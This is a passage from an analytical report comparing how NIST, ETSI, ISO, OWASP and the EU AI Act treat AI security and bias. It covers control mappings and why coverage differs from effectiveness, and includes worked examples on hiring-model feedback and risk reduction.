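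The attacks that the overlays address are also changing. NIST chose the controls by matching its catalogue with its 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft successor that concentrates on attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December. The draft will probably matter more for the overlays for agents than for the one for predictive AI.

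### Where NIST puts bias

According to the project page, the overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. Bias is outside those aims, even though one of the outline's two examples is a hiring model. Bias comes up once in the eleven worked controls, in a warning that a small configuration change could introduce it. A team that followed this advice would look for bias when it changed the model, but could easily miss bias that the model had from the start, as the bank's loan model did.

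The hiring example also has a problem that the outline does not mention. The employer updates the model after interviews and hires, so the model learns only about candidates it recommended. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and half of each group would do well in the job. The model recommends 50 from group A and 5 from group B, and the employer hires them all. About 25 hires from group A and two or three from group B will succeed. If the developer retrains the model to favor applicants who resemble past successes, the training data will contain about ten times as many successes from group A, and the model may recommend even fewer people from group B next time.

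NIST deals with bias mainly in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. The framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI include security and resilience, as well as fairness with harmful bias managed. Under Measure, one of the framework's four functions, organisations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. NIST sets no limit on how large a gap between groups may be and does not choose between fairness criteria. That is reasonable, because no single criterion suits every decision, but it means an employer could satisfy this item by measuring and documenting a large gap.

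Other organisations set a similar boundary. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. They place fairness under AI safety, but want organisations to manage security and safety together.

NIST is also writing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Pillitteri and Vassilev listed a cybersecurity profile for the AI Risk Management Framework as being planned. So the employer with the hiring model could be working from four NIST documents. The risk is that the security team completes the overlay while nobody takes responsibility for the framework that covers bias.

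Incident response may bring the subjects closer together. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on incidents involving AI, including both attacks and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the agency's existing incident response guide as future work, and NIST may also produce new resources for model developers.

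### ETSI's separate standard for AI

ETSI first published its requirements as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It had 13 principles, which ETSI (2025) broke down into 72 items that an organisation could track. The successor, EN 304 223, became a European Standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies don't have to follow it unless a contract or law requires it.

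ETSI describes its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as existing good practice alongside "novel measures". It treats AI security as part of cybersecurity, but its case for a separate document sounds like the distinct-controls view, because it cites AI's "distinct differences compared to traditional software", such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

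Many of the existing provisions would look familiar in any security standard. They require organisations to keep an inventory of their assets, log what users do, publish a way to report vulnerabilities and plan for recovery. Others apply old controls to AI models. For example, developers who share parts of a model must publish cryptographic hashes of them, and those who let outsiders query a model must use controls such as rate limits.

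A smaller group of provisions would make little sense for ordinary software. Developers must record how and where they obtained public training data. They should note at least the web address and the time of collection, so that they can later check whether a reported poisoning attack reached their data. ETSI acknowledges that people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The standard also recommends logging changes to system prompts and treating a major update as a new model, with new security testing.

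Other provisions deal with the flaws that remain. If developers can't resolve a threat, they must tell the organisations that run the system, and those organisations must tell their users. Lohn and Hoffman recommended something similar in 2022. ETSI also warns that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems after organisations have applied controls, so following the standard doesn't guarantee that a system will be safe enough to use.

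The provision on adversarial attacks is the least satisfactory. It requires developers and operators to design AI systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks" but sets no success rate. Even the most robust image classifiers still fail under many attacks, so they would not comply under a strict reading, while almost any effort would pass under a loose one. ETSI's companion document on assessing conformity may help assessors choose between these readings. None of the standard's provisions requires a test for algorithmic bias.

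### ISO's standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out a management system for AI, much as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. An organisation can obtain a certificate for either. According to OWASP's *General controls*, part of its AI Exchange guide, 42001 fully covers AI governance but contains little about engineering. The standard does not explain how to train a model, trace where data came from or keep validating a model in use. ISO/IEC 5338 deals with those tasks by extending an older standard on the software life cycle.

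ISO/IEC 27090, which was still in development in 2025, is meant to give guidance on security threats to AI systems, so it will be the closest ISO counterpart to ETSI's standard. According to OWASP, Rob van der Veer, the founder of the AI Exchange, was then working on it and was also a co-editor on European standards for the AI Act.

The AI Exchange rates ISO/IEC 5338 as "fully" covering its control on AI development, but that rating is not independent, because Van der Veer was also the standard's lead author.

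ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, concluded in its 2023 report *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* that general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001, which covers quality management, can reduce some of the risks to AI if organisations get specific guidance on applying them. It reasoned that AI is in essence software. ENISA's support for extending existing standards was qualified, because it also found gaps, including in tracing the origin of data and AI components, and in tests and measures suited to machine learning. ETSI has since tried to fill the gap in tracing origins with its rules on documenting data.

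### Which risks match older controls

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026, is a set of tables that match 51 AI vulnerabilities from four lists with controls in 25 frameworks. The frameworks include those of NIST and ISO and the EU's AI Act. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001 can look up prompt injection and see which of the standard's controls are relevant.

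The crosswalk's summary is less useful for telling good matches from bad ones. An earlier version, reproduced in pkgstats' *genai security crosswalk*, has a table with a tick for every combination of framework and risk list shown, so older standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 get the same ticks as those written for AI. A tick seems to mean only that somebody found at least one relevant control.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) is a non-profit that publishes a widely used list of security controls. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* reports that many of its older safeguards apply directly to AI systems, including those on asset management, secure configuration, identity, logging, vulnerability management and suppliers. But the guide lists four risks as unique to language models: prompt injection, poisoning of the documents a model looks up, tools with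 too many permissions, and model updates by the provider.

Those four differ in how new they are. Least privilege already deals with excess permissions. Updates by the provider are harder to handle, because change control normally assumes that an organisation decides when its software changes, while a company that rents a model may find that it behaves differently without warning. ETSI's standard requires whoever runs the system to tell users before updating a model, and recommends that developers offer previews and numbered versions. Ordinary change control works again once these measures are in place.

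Judged by what the controls actually do, the matches vary a good deal.

| AI risk | Nearest older control | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Tools with too many permissions | Least privilege | Well, though a permitted action can still do harm |
| Tampering with model files | Hashes and digital signatures | Well, if the original file was sound |
| Runaway costs from heavy use | Quotas and rate limits | Well |
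| Model updates by a provider | Change control | Well, but only if the provider gives notice |
| Data poisoned before collection | Provenance records | Partly, since they help after someone finds the problem |
| Adversarial examples | Input validation | Poorly, because the altered input is usually valid |
| Prompt injection | Input validation | Poorly, because attackers can reword an instruction |
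| Unfair decisions | None aimed at fairness | Logs can supply the evidence, but no security control sets the test |

Judging by OWASP's AI Exchange, management processes carry over to AI much better than technical defences do. OWASP says the ISO/IEC 27000 series fully covers the process of running a security programme for AI, provided the programme includes things like training data and model parameters. It also sees "no need for an isolated secure development framework for AI". But it says controls specific to AI mostly require deep AI expertise, so security teams typically depend on AI engineers for them.

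OWASP also includes measuring discrimination in the continuous testing it recommends for secure development, although bias is usually treated as separate from security.

### Why a match is not proof that a control works

A crosswalk shows coverage, the share of risks for which an organisation has at least one relevant control. Effectiveness is how much those controls reduce harm. Let $r_i$ be the yearly loss that an organisation would expect from risk $i$ without any control, and let $e_i$ be the share of that loss that its control prevents. The overall reduction in risk is

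$$\frac{\sum_i r_i e_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

Suppose that, without controls, a company would expect to lose $100,000 a year from leaked keys and $400,000 from prompt injection. It adopts access controls that prevent 90 percent of the first loss and a text filter that prevents 10 percent of the second. It has covered both risks but prevented only $130,000 of the $500,000 loss, or 26 percent. A second company facing the same losses does nothing about leaked keys but restricts its AI assistant tightly enough to prevent 80 percent of the loss from prompt injection. It has covered only half the risks but prevented 64 percent of the total loss.

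The published tables seldom contain anything like $e_i$. For instance, the research organisation RAND lists continuous monitoring for unusual inputs and outputs as a control for prompt injection. It says that the control "helps detect and respond to" crafted inputs, but not whether it helps a lot or hardly at all.

Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, an earlier version of OWASP's tool, lets users tick the frameworks they follow and get a score, but labels the score "unvalidated" until they upload results from security tests. Test results are better evidence, although they mainly show how a system did against the attacks the testers tried.

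How well a framework covers a risk is partly a matter of opinion. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, rated five frameworks against ten causes of failure. They gave the older ISO/IEC 27001 "None" and the newer ISO/IEC 42001 "Full" for AI decisions that nobody can explain, a result that supports writing separate standards for AI. But they gave ISO/IEC 27001 "Full" and ISO/IEC 42001 only "Partial" for exposure through suppliers. None of the five frameworks had any provision for employees who use AI tools without permission.

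Their paper also shows how unstable such ratings are. One of the ten causes is a "governance vacuum", in which no department is responsible for staff's use of AI. Their table rates all five frameworks as partly covering it, but their text says none of them addresses it. Commercial interest can affect ratings too. Cisco's report compares its own framework with four alternatives on seven points, and only Cisco's gets "Yes" on all seven.

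Certificates have the same weakness. Darapaneni and colleagues note that SolarWinds held ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 attestations, two common forms of security assurance, the whole time attackers controlled its build process.

### How EU law divides attacks from bias

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job candidates or assess people's credit. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it names attacks that traditional security laws don't usually mention. *From Models to Services* (2026) summarises the article as requiring high-risk systems to resist data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, but the Act itself calls for measures against these attacks only "where appropriate".

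Article 15 mainly covers how a system behaves when someone interferes with it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from preventing theft or copying of the underlying model, which the Act addresses elsewhere. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them against attacks and protect their cybersecurity. A company that makes a small hiring model has no such duty to protect its weights, though it has commercial reasons to do so.

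Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take steps to prevent or reduce them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative, and have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) derives risks such as irrelevant data, erroneous data and unsuitable statistical properties from Article 10. The Act also lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Without that permission, many could not test for bias by group.

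The division between the two articles is incomplete because Article 15 also covers bias that comes from a system's own outputs. If a system keeps learning after its release, the developer has to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into it. NIST's hiring example, which learns from the candidates it recommended, would need such measures in Europe, but the overlay outline doesn't call for them.

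*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that phrases in the AI Act such as "appropriate level" and "as resilient as possible" suit a law covering every kind of AI but make detailed standards necessary. OWASP argues in the AI Exchange that ISO/IEC 27001 is about controls, while the AI Act is more about outcomes, so a company also needs a way to show that it has reduced its risks enough.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and the new dates

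The EU has also linked the AI Act to the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, from routers to accounting software. A high-risk AI system that is such a product and meets those requirements is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity shows the required level of protection. In this respect, the EU treats AI security as an extension of general product security.

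The presumption does not cover accuracy or robustness, which remain separate duties under Article 15, or bias in data, which falls under Article 10. Makers are also supposed to consider poisoning and adversarial attacks when they assess their product's cybersecurity risks, so they can't rely on an assessment that treats the model as ordinary code. A maker could still assess these risks badly, and the presumption's value will depend on how closely assessors examine the model.

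Most of these duties are not yet in force. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. As adopted, the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from 11 December 2027. In the meantime, a European employer with a biased hiring model is subject to discrimination and data protection laws that predate the AI Act.
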